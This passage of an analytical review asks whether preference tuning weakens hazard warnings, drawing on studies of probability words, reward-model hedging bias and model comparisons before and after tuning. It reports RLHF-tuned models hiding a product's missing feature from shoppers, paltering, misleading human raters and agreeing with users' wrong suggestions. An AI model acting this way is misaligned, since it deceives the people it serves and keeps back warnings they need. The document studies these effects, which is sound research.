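If a model rewrites "DANGER: high voltage" as "Caution: high voltage", the worst outcome the label officially indicates drops from death to a moderate injury. To a safety engineer, the new label is wrong, though someone who has never seen the definitions may not notice much difference. This kind of error is easy to check for because only three signal words are defined.

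The Common Alerting Protocol, the OASIS format for public alerts, has senders code severity, certainty and urgency separately. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *CAP Alert Elements* explains the codes. Severity runs from "Extreme", an extraordinary threat to life or property, through "Severe" and "Moderate" to "Minor". Certainty can be "Observed", "Likely" (at least 50%), "Possible" (below 50%) or "Unlikely" (not expected to occur). Urgency runs from "Immediate" to "Past", when people no longer need to act. A forecaster can therefore describe a flood as severe but only possible, and software can check that a translated alert keeps all the codes.

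The separation isn't perfect. The guide defines "Moderate" severity as a "possible threat to life or property", which mixes probability into severity. A 10% chance of flooding fits both "Possible" and "Unlikely", and "Likely" covers everything from an even chance to near certainty. The format also allows free text, which a model could soften without changing the codes, and many people would read only the text. A checker could at least look for mismatches between the text and the codes.

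### Whether readers follow the tables

The most thorough tests are of the IPCC's standard for probability words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. One group had no guidance, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

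Participants without the printed ranges gave "very likely" a median of 86%, against an official range above 90%. They gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median, 33%, although the IPCC uses "very unlikely" for chances below 10%. With printed ranges, the medians were 90% for "very likely", 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". Double negatives that were hard to follow may explain part of the poor result for "very unlikely". The researchers had altered some sentences to get enough negative examples, and one read that it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent".

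Budescu and other researchers later ran a similar survey in 17 languages. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), they collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples, and in every sample people interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A "very likely" disaster therefore sounded less probable than the scientists meant, and a "very unlikely" one more probable.

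Printing the range beside the word helped in every sample and made interpretations more similar across languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, it doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme words. Most answers still fell outside the official ranges. Wintle and colleagues suggest that the IPCC's overlapping categories partly explain this, since a reader who sees "likely (>66%)" may not realise that the range extends to 100%.

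The American and NATO tables did better. This table gives the share of best estimates that fell within the official range.

| Experiment | Standard | Word alone | Word with range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budescu and colleagues | IPCC | 47% | 59% |
| Survey in 17 languages | IPCC | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues | US intelligence | 59% | 82% |
| Mandel and Irwin | NATO | 40% | 69% |

The "word alone" figures aren't strictly comparable, because some participants had access to a table and others didn't. Access made little difference, mainly because people rarely opened the table. In the survey in 17 languages, participants clicked the link to it only one time in eight. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, 47% of those with a link ever opened the table, usually for about two of the eight sentences. Their answers were only slightly closer to the official ranges than those of people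 with no table.

Readers may also forget what a standard says. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, analysed answers from 1,202 people in the United States and Canada who had first looked at a version of NATO's table, in which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Participants then read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. Among those who saw only the word, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. More than a third answered within a point of 50%, and 11% gave roughly 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people have trouble turning a probability word into a number at all.

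Another group in the same experiment saw only the range, and 69% of their best estimates were correct, the same as in the group that saw both, so adding the word didn't improve accuracy. In medicine, adding a word may even do harm. Mandel and Irwin describe a study by Knapp and colleagues in which people read about the risks of a cancer treatment. Those who saw a word such as "common" with "up to 1 in 10" overestimated the risks much more than those who saw only "up to 1 in 10". Of these experiments, this is the closest to a drug leaflet, and it suggests that a number doesn't fully cancel the effect of a badly chosen word.

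High scores in these experiments are also easier to get when the numerical range appears beside the word. Someone who reads "likely (60–90%)" and is asked what the writer meant can copy a number from the brackets. A correct answer shows that the reader saw the official meaning, but not that they would act on the warning by packing a bag or calling a doctor. Windschitl and Weber found that context changes how certain people feel even when they have a numerical forecast, which is a reason to test decisions as well.

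### Objections and replies

The evidence that readers ignore tables supports Kent's poets. Budescu replies that writers should print a range every time they use a probability word, and that the IPCC should redraw its categories to match everyday usage. He and other researchers based new ranges on how American participants interpreted the words, then checked them against answers from Australia and the UK. About 40% of those answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) makes the full case for building tables this way.

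The participants' answers were the same in both calculations, so the improvement came from changing the definitions they were compared with. If authors then chose their words by the new table, readers would understand them correctly more often. But people usually take "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC does, so scientists who are 97% sure would need another phrase. Wintle and colleagues similarly suggest reserving some words for the most extreme probabilities.

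Some IPCC authors saw no need for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, as saying that officials from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none "raised any serious objection". Another author, Shreekant Gupta, thought the IPCC should consider the findings carefully. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the officials understood the terms, because people who misunderstand a probability word usually don't know it. Kent's board had approved "serious possibility" without noticing that its members disagreed about what it meant.

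The other main objection is that numbers imply more precision than the evidence supports. The UK government uses words in intelligence reports for this reason, since most of the judgements don't rest on quantitative data. Budescu and colleagues answer that a range can be as wide as the evidence requires. An author could write "likely (66–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80–90%)" for another. Participants who were shown narrower ranges also gave lowest and highest probability estimates that were closer together, which suggests that readers notice how precise a range is.

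Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts added numbers out of ten to their forecasts between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look like scientific measurements. According to Barnes, who ran the trial, they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgements behind them. Barnes promoted the scheme and the trial was not a controlled test, but the account suggests that writers can learn to accept the numbers. Readers benefit only if the numbers stay in the text, so a model that shortens "very unlikely (1/10)" to "very unlikely" removes the part that helped most in the experiments.

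## What preference data and reward models favour

Preference tuning weakens warnings only if answers with weaker warnings tend to earn higher rewards. Researchers can check for this by counting hedges in the answers raters chose and in those they rejected, or by changing an answer's wording and seeing whether a reward model's score changes. Most such tests have found that hedges lower the score, which would make warnings more direct. A few found the opposite, and hardly any of the tests involved hazards.

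### How a small preference can have a large effect

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to pairwise choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give it in this form, where r is the reward model's score for an answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and adding 5 points to both scores doesn't change those chances. Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made.

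Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, set out what happens when developers train a language model on those scores. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a number called β. In the best trade-off between reward and penalty, each answer's probability follows a simple rule:

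new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. A small β weakens the penalty and gives the reward more influence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's warning about the liver drug is "This drug causes serious liver damage in about 1 in 100 patients" half of the time and the softer "This drug may affect the liver in some people" the other half. Raters prefer the softer warning by 55 to 45.

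1. For the Bradley–Terry formula to give 55%, the softer warning's reward must be higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.
2. If β is 0.1, dividing the gap by β gives 2.0, and e^2.0 is about 7.4.
3. The odds of the softer warning therefore rise from 1 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, which is 88% of outputs.

Almost half of the raters wanted the stronger warning, but users would now see it only 12% of the time. The result depends heavily on β and on how common the softer warning was before tuning:

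| β | Softer warning, starting from 50% | Softer warning, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.02 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Researchers use values this low. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, set β to 0.1 for DPO, and Lamparth and colleagues set it to 0.02 in an RLHF experiment. DPO's training formula has the same Bradley–Terry form, so the same arithmetic applies. However, β means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore agree on the better answer in every pair and still produce different language models. A test that checks only which answer scores higher could miss the difference.

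The formula describes where training would end up if it fully solved the trade-off, and real training may stop well short of that. A real model also chooses among many possible answers, and raters seldom compare two that differ only in how they describe a risk. Still, the example shows why small preferences are worth looking for, though a 55–45 split in a sample of 100 ratings could easily be chance. If raters instead preferred the stronger warning by 55 to 45, the same calculation would put that warning at 88%.

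### Hedges in chosen and rejected answers

The illustration depends on raters preferring softer wording. Zhou and colleagues, who ran the trivia game with the AI agent Marvin, also looked for such preferences in training data. Their 2024 audit covered four public datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The datasets included OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations.

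Raters leaned towards plain statements over those with hedges or boosters (words like "definitely"). In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than boosted ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, while boosters appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones.

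These counts can't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Hedged answers may have been worse in other ways, because a writer who doesn't know something is more likely to hedge.

Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model more directly, using questions about capital cities and 30 common answer openings, such as "I think it's". Plain statements had a mean score of 4.03, boosted ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements would mean that the plain one is preferred more than 99% of the time. Raters' preference for plain texts was far weaker, so the reward model may have exaggerated it. However, the two tests used very different texts, and short trivia answers contain little besides phrasing that could affect the score.

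A language model trained on such rewards would tend to drop hedges, both from warnings and from reassurances such as "probably safe", so these results don't predict vaguer warnings. The audit also doesn't cover numbers. "In about 1 in 100 patients" is neither a hedge nor a booster, so a count of hedges wouldn't change if a model left it out.

Ordinary users may share the raters' tastes. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare answers from two chatbots. It cautions that, when interpreting the votes, longer, more confident or more conversational answers may have beaten cautious ones even when the information was about equally good, but it does not measure this effect.

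### Confidence and correctness

A cleaner test compares copies of the same answer that differ only in stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) added a confidence rating to each answer in nearly 3,000 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The ratings were random numbers from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They then scored the answers with ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2, a language model tuned with DPO. A DPO model can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a score for each answer.

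| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer against worse answer, no ratings | 2,737 to 231 | 2,240 to 745 |
| Better answer, high rating against low rating | 2,884 to 89 | 1,780 to 1,205 |
| Worse answer, high rating against low rating | 2,598 to 374 | 1,755 to 1,222 |
| Better answer with low rating against worse answer with high rating | 1,198 to 1,754 | 1,922 to 1,063 |

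When the answers were identical and good, ArmoRM gave the copy with the high rating a better score 97% of the time. The last row is more worrying, because the ratings led ArmoRM to favour the worse answer in 59% of pairs, compared with 8% without ratings. Tulu 2 had a much milder form of the same bias and still favoured the better answer in most pairs.

However, Leng and colleagues point out that training data for reward models generally lacks confidence ratings at the end of answers, so ArmoRM may have scored "Confidence: 9" as something like a good grade. The rating also describes how reliable the answer is, not how likely a hazard is.

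Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used ordinary sentences instead. They tested five reward models, including the one then leading the updated RewardBench 2 and the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 audit. For questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, they compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible answers in this order:

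1. Correct and plain
2. Correct and hedged
3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and plain

All five reward models broke this order by scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking a correct answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. Some of the best open reward models in 2026 were thus still biased against hedges.

Some of the five reward models linked confidence with correctness, but only weakly. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on questions it got right. The correlation ranged from almost 0 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for the best, where 1 is a perfect match. A language model trained on such scores would have little incentive to hedge only when it was likely to be wrong.

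It isn't clear how much of this applies to warnings. A reward model might heavily penalise "I'm not entirely sure", which is a strong admission of the speaker's own uncertainty, but hardly penalise "This drug may cause liver damage". The latter describes the drug, in standard medical wording that raters have probably read many times and that is probably common in reward models' training data.

### Vague answers without hedges

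Bharadwaj and colleagues define vagueness as making many broad claims in place of a few specific ones, so an answer can be vague without hedging. They give the example "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". This contains no hedges, but it tells the reader less than a single explanation of how exercise reduces the risk of diabetes.

Researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions about research on language processing and rewrite each answer to be vaguer. GPT-4o then rewrote the vague version to be specific again, at roughly the same length. Both versions had therefore been rewritten, so a reward model couldn't favour one merely because GPT-4o had polished it. Four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with the majority of three human judges in more than half the pairs. The human judges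 were the researchers, who knew what they were testing, so their preference for specific answers may be stronger than other people's. Three commercial models acting as judges also favoured vague answers more often than the humans did.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. A warning such as "This drug affects the liver, digestion and general wellbeing" contains no hedge and would be hard to mark as an error, but it omits the odds of harm, the severity and what to do if your eyes turn yellow. A reward model that scores hedges low and broad claims high could favour such a sentence, which sounds confident without alarming readers. This is the best support in the reward-model studies for the idea that tuning softens warnings, although research questions are very different from drug leaflets.

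In the same experiment, reward models scored answers in list form higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred them about as often. In a sample of the reward models' training data, raters had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair was a list. The experiment didn't test the order of items, which determines whether a warning gets buried in a list.

### Data and judges that reward hedging

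Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, found the reverse of the bias against hedges when language models judged answers about images. They took 96 answers from LLaVA, an open model that handles both images and text, changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", while keeping the claims about the image the same.

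| Judge | Score for original | Score for edited version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

All three increases were statistically significant, and each judge flagged slightly fewer of the edited answers as containing invented details. The edits combined hedges with formal openings, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the hedges. The researchers also counted hedges in VLFeedback, a large set of image questions with preference labels from language models. Preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones, and "appears to be" was 1.85 times as common. A model hedged more after it was tuned on these labels.

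These results may differ from those for trivia because the judges had a different task. Liang and colleagues asked judges about answers that might describe things missing from the image, and "there appears to be a dog" is harder to call false than "there is a dog". In a quiz, a hedge adds nothing for a judge who only wants to know whether the answer is right. If so, raters who check medical answers for false claims would encourage hedged warnings, while raters who look for clear answers would encourage plain ones. No study here compared the two sets of instructions on the same answers, so this remains a guess.

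Puri and Prakash produced more direct evidence that the bias follows the data. As a harmless comparison for another experiment, they trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as preferred. The politer answers turned out to contain 37% more hedges. They were also 29% longer, and 41% of them had an exclamation mark where the other answer had none. The correlation between how many more hedges an answer had than its rival and how much better it scored rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 afterwards.

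Nobody had labelled those pairs for hedging, so the reward model seems to have learned to favour hedges along with politeness. The correlation doesn't prove this, since the model could be rewarding length or warmth that accompanies hedges. The correlation is also modest and comes from a single training run. Even so, it fits the VLFeedback result and suggests that a developer who asks raters to favour a kind and courteous manner could get more hedging without asking for it.

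Developers can also choose to penalise hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models in which the judge counts a hedge as an error if the image is clear. A separate formula reduces the reward for each phrase such as "possibly", "might be" or "A or B" beyond an allowance that depends on the caption's length. These penalties are meant to stop the model from avoiding errors by never committing to anything. That makes sense for captions, because the judge can check them against the image. The allowance would need more care in medical answers, where an accurate summary of limited evidence about ten side effects might need ten hedges.

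Something similar has happened with length. Fein and colleagues found that the older OpenAssistant model favoured long answers, as critics of RLHF would expect. Several newer reward models favoured short answers, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. A reward model that penalises length might also favour an answer that omits a warning, but the test used school mathematics problems, so it couldn't show this.

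### Tests with dangerous advice

Puri and Prakash came closest to testing hazard warnings. They built pairs of answers, one sound and one harmful, to everyday questions about medicine, home safety, money and five other subjects. In one example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. Both answers correctly identify the likely cause. The sound one says a medical professional needs to see the child today to rule out something like meningitis, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

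Two leading open reward models scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test pairs. This is good evidence that the reward models don't simply favour whatever is most reassuring. But the pairs contrast sound advice with advice that could harm a layperson who followed it, not a strong version of a correct warning with a slightly milder one, a change that would be hard to notice in a deployed chatbot.

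The politeness training also made the reward models worse at scoring the harmful answer lower. After it, one of the two models scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of all pairs and 22% of the medical ones. With all of the model's weights retrained instead of a small set of added ones, the figures were 19% and 40%. The politeness training pairs contained no harmful advice. In one pair, both answers to a question about afternoon headaches recommended water, breaks and a doctor if the pain continued. The politer answer sympathised with the user but left out caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes.

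Puri and Prakash offer two possible explanations. The reward model may have learned to score reassurance higher, since polite answers tended to be less specific and the harmful test answers were more reassuring. Or it may have learned to score hedges higher, which were more common in the harmful test answers. The first explanation would support the worry that rewarding a pleasant manner weakens warnings, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The researchers also didn't train a language model with the altered reward model, so its effect on actual warnings is unknown.

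Incorrect labels did far more damage than politeness. When the researchers labelled the harmful answer as preferred in 1,000 medical pairs, the reward model favoured harmful advice in 88% of test pairs. It did so in all 100 pairs about home safety, although the training pairs did not cover that subject. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, which was still higher than the other reward model's original score. A developer who chose a reward model by its benchmark score could therefore pick one that favours dangerous reassurance.

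Users can also push a reward model towards reassurance by saying what they hope to hear. Fein and colleagues took questions that their five reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The questions were mostly factual, but people often ask about risks in the same way, as in "I can take these two together, can't I?" A reward model that favours agreement would favour "yes" too often.

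All of these tests leave out most of what makes a warning strong. Some vary hedges, confidence ratings, vagueness or politeness, and others compare sound advice with dangerous advice. None compares "serious liver damage" with "liver problems", or "call your doctor immediately" with "call your doctor when convenient", in answers that are otherwise the same. Raters who like a calm tone might choose the milder wording 55% of the time, and neither a count of hedges nor a test with plainly harmful advice would reveal that preference.

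## Comparisons of models before and after preference tuning

Researchers measure the effects of preference tuning by giving the same prompts to a model before and after tuning and comparing the answers. This is more direct evidence than preference data and reward scores, which show only what tuning encourages. Several studies compare a base model with a finished chat model, which has also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so either stage could explain a difference. The comparisons measured traits relevant to warnings, such as hedging, stated confidence, willingness to report unwelcome facts, and emotional tone, but none used hazard warnings.

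### More boosters and higher stated confidence

Zhou and colleagues looked for the training stage at which models start to sound confident. They gave exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to three OpenAI models: davinci (a base model), text-davinci-002 (an SFT model) and text-davinci-003 (trained with RLHF). Most of the prompts asked the model to express how certain it was. They then searched the answers for 105 expressions of uncertainty and 76 expressions of certainty that they had collected from models' earlier output.

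The base and SFT models used more hedges than boosters, but the RLHF model used more boosters. Meta's open model Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, although the chat versions had been through both SFT and RLHF. This is the most direct evidence that preference tuning changes the balance of hedges and boosters, and it suggests that tuning does not make answers vaguer.

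In a larger test of nine tuned models, two of the smaller ones, Llama 2 7B and Claude Instant, did not show this reversal and still hedged more often than they boosted. The OpenAI models may also differ in more than their last training stage, since OpenAI released them as products and not as a controlled series. The prompts asked the models to signal their certainty, which users rarely do. When the nine tuned models got the questions without that request, only about 5% of their answers contained a hedge or a booster. A user would mostly have seen plain statements, which people in the trivia game trusted almost as much as boosted ones.

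Leng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning. They compared two open SFT models with their preference-tuned versions. Llama 3 8B had been tuned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and Tulu 2 7B with DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice commonsense questions, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models' ratings were spread along the scale, while those of both tuned models clustered near the top.

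Higher ratings would be justified if the tuned models were also right more often. The researchers checked this with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They compared SFT models with tuned versions on six sets of questions, using two kinds of prompt for each set. The table shows how often the gap shrank.

| Comparison | Gap smaller after tuning | Gap larger after tuning |
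| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT against PPO | 9 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT against PPO | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT against DPO | 6 | 6 |

By this measure, calibration improved in 13 of the 24 PPO comparisons, although Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO made it worse. The clearest improvement came when Llama 3 solved school mathematics problems step by step. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and the gap fell from 44 percentage points to 26. Most of the other changes were small. Tuned models therefore stated higher confidence, and higher accuracy justified some of the increase.

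*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) suggests that preference tuning can cause overconfidence even without raters who dislike hedges. Researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in three ways on identical data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and a form of reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The DPO pairs didn't reflect anyone's taste in wording, because the preferred answer was the one used for SFT and the rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong option or, for some tasks, an empty string. DPO keeps rewarding a model for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so removing every stylistic bias from the ratings might not prevent overconfidence. However, the experiment used only one small model, which its developer had already tuned.

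Confidence can also mean the probability that a model assigns to the words it produces. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their finished chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers in which the model's average probability per token (a word or piece of a word) was at least 95%. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the chat versions made between 560 and 2,061.

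Some of the increase came from the chat format, the markers that tell a model where a user's message ends and its own begins. The researchers repeated the test on three pairs and removed the format in one condition:

| Near-certain errors | Base model | Chat version, chat format | Chat version, plain format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |
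| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |

Removing the format eliminated about half of the increase in overconfidence for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3. These results support a weaker claim than that of Huang and colleagues, who attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the models' weights. The format increases overconfidence only because the models were trained on it, but a chat model's confidence evidently depends a lot on how the question is formatted.

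They also followed one Llama model through successive training stages. SFT narrowed the range of likely answers, and preference tuning increased the top answer's lead over the others. Both stages therefore contributed to the difference between base and chat models, and comparing only those models can't separate the two effects.

Readers don't see these probabilities, so "These two medicines are safe together" looks the same to them whether the model gave the words a probability of 60% or 99%. The finding matters most for software that withholds an answer, or sends it to a person for checking, when its probability is low. Such a filter would let through more false reassurances from the chat versions.

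### Unwelcome facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLHF makes models less likely to tell people things they would rather not hear, which often include warnings. (The first author is not the Liang who studied hedges in answers about images.) The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for the truth.

In each scenario, an AI assistant helped a shopper choose between three products. The shopper wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support, but could see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or didn't know. They ran 3,600 scenarios, and another language model classified what the assistant told the shopper. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B made a positive claim about the feature.

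| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product had the feature | 88% | 98% |
| Nothing either way | 21% | 85% |
| The product lacked the feature | 12% | 68% |

When the product lacked the feature, the model disclosed this 62% of the time before RLHF and 26% afterwards. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the model's beliefs, and concluded that RLHF had damaged its commitment to reporting the truth much more than its knowledge of it.

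Of the before-and-after comparisons, this one comes closest to showing a weakened warning. If the product were a medicine and the desired feature were "safe with alcohol", the same behaviour would turn a warning into a reassurance. However, the RLHF here rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction, which favours pleasant falsehoods when the user can't check them. Developers who use expert raters, or who let raters see the facts, might get a very different result. The models were also small by current standards.

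*Machine Bullshit* also reports that RLHF increased "weasel words", such as "may help in some cases", by 26.8%, and paltering by 57.8%. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Human annotators barely agreed on how to apply these categories, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although the model that labelled the responses matched the majority of annotators in 70% to 90% of cases. If the results hold, one round of tuning made the model's answers both more falsely positive and more evasive.

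Raters may fail to correct this because tuning can also make errors harder to spot, and a rater who can't tell that a reassuring answer is wrong will reward it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. Their approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but the answers were hardly any more correct. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose from 41% to 65%.

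Users can also invite reassurance by the way they ask. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how far a stated opinion or an added "right?" sways language models, including four open models with published versions from different stages of training. Training after the base stage made all four more likely to agree with a user's stated opinion. The effect of the user's opinion grew most in OLMo 3.1 32B, from 19 points to 42 at the DPO stage. Adding "right?" to a question shifted that model's answers by 9 points at the base stage and by 16 after DPO.

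The smaller OLMo 3 7B responded to "right?" only after a later stage of reinforcement learning, so DPO isn't always responsible. Recent leading models in the study resisted "right?", which suggests that their developers use some training step that the open recipes lack, though the researchers couldn't identify it. Results from open models may therefore exaggerate how easily a current commercial chatbot drops a warning and agrees with its user.

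### A model that learned to hedge

The main result in the opposite direction comes from Liang and colleagues. They tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B with DPO on the labels that favoured hedged answers about images, then counted the hedges in its answers on three tests. The labels came from GPT-4V's ratings.

| Test | Hedges before DPO | Hedges after DPO | Answers with a hedge, before | Answers with a hedge, after |
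| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

Across the three tests, hedges became 2.3 times as common after tuning. Because the researchers started from one model, applied one kind of tuning and used the same questions before and after, the comparison shows that preference tuning can make a model hedge more.

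Longer answers could explain part of the increase, since the table gives total hedges rather than hedges per hundred words. Liang and colleagues compared hedges in preferred and rejected answers only for pairs of similar length, but they didn't restrict the training pairs in the same way. They also don't report the average length of LLaVA's answers before and after DPO.

Longer answers probably don't explain the whole increase in hedging. For that, LLaVA's answers on AMBER would have had to become 2.2 times as long, yet the share of the objects in each picture that they mentioned rose only from 51.8% to 54.3%. Individual hedges also grew at very different rates, with "possibly" becoming 1.2 times as common and "seems to be" 4.1 times as common. If the model had only written more in the same style, the two should have grown by similar amounts. Counting hedges per hundred words would settle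 the question.

The list of hedges included "slightly" and "relatively", which usually describe degree rather than certainty. Without those two words, the AMBER count still rises from 1,331 to 2,817, so including them doesn't explain the increase.

As hedging increased, the share of AMBER answers that mentioned something absent from the image fell slightly, from 35.6% to 32.7%. The hedges may sometimes have been appropriate, because LLaVA often described things that weren't there. Hedging is less justified when a model summarises a reliable warning. For example, if a leaflet states as fact that a drug causes liver damage, a summary saying the drug "appears to cause liver damage" misrepresents it.

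### Flatter summaries

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning flattens the emotional tone of summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, first with SFT and then with either PPO or DPO. In their illustration, an SFT summary that called a situation "deeply concerning" became a neutral statement of fact after RLHF.

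They used automatic classifiers to score the sentiment of each summary, then calculated the variance of the scores, which is low if every summary sounds neutral. The table gives their results at different values of β, the strength of the pull towards the starting model. The percentages in the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
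| SFT only | none | 0.210 | none |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |

Every tuned model was flatter than the SFT model. The three PPO results were falls of 12% to 65%, with an average of 40%. That average is close to the paper's headline figure for RLHF, a fall of 30% to 40%, but none of the three results is in that range. For DPO the paper gives a fall of 25% to 30%, and only the middle setting is in that range.

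A bigger problem is that the proposed explanation conflicts with how the KL penalty works. Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the lower variance to this penalty, which they think suppresses rare, emotional words. But the penalty doesn't discourage words that the SFT model used freely. A larger β should keep the summaries closer to those of the SFT model and bring the variance back towards 0.210. In the PPO results, the variance fell to 0.073 instead. The DPO results have the same pattern, although β also limits departures from the starting model there.

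Something other than the penalty's normal effect must therefore explain the trend. The researchers may have recorded the settings in reverse, used a different model as the reference point, or changed something else between runs. Their other evidence against the KL penalty is weaker than it looks. In the underlying table, about 82% of the penalty's own influence on emotional words was negative, compared with 58% for the reward model and 75% for clipping, a feature of PPO that limits the size of each update. The researchers report the 82% as the penalty's share of all negative influence, but the three figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of one total.

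An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), adds to the doubts. It gives PPO variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 for the same models, kinds of text and three values of β. Elsewhere it gives 0.121 for PPO, as the later paper does, but it doesn't explain the difference in scale. It attributes 62% of the suppression to the KL penalty. Both papers report that flattening was worse in Finnish and Hungarian than in English, but in the later one the Finnish and Hungarian summaries had more sentiment variance than the English ones, which would normally mean they were less flat.

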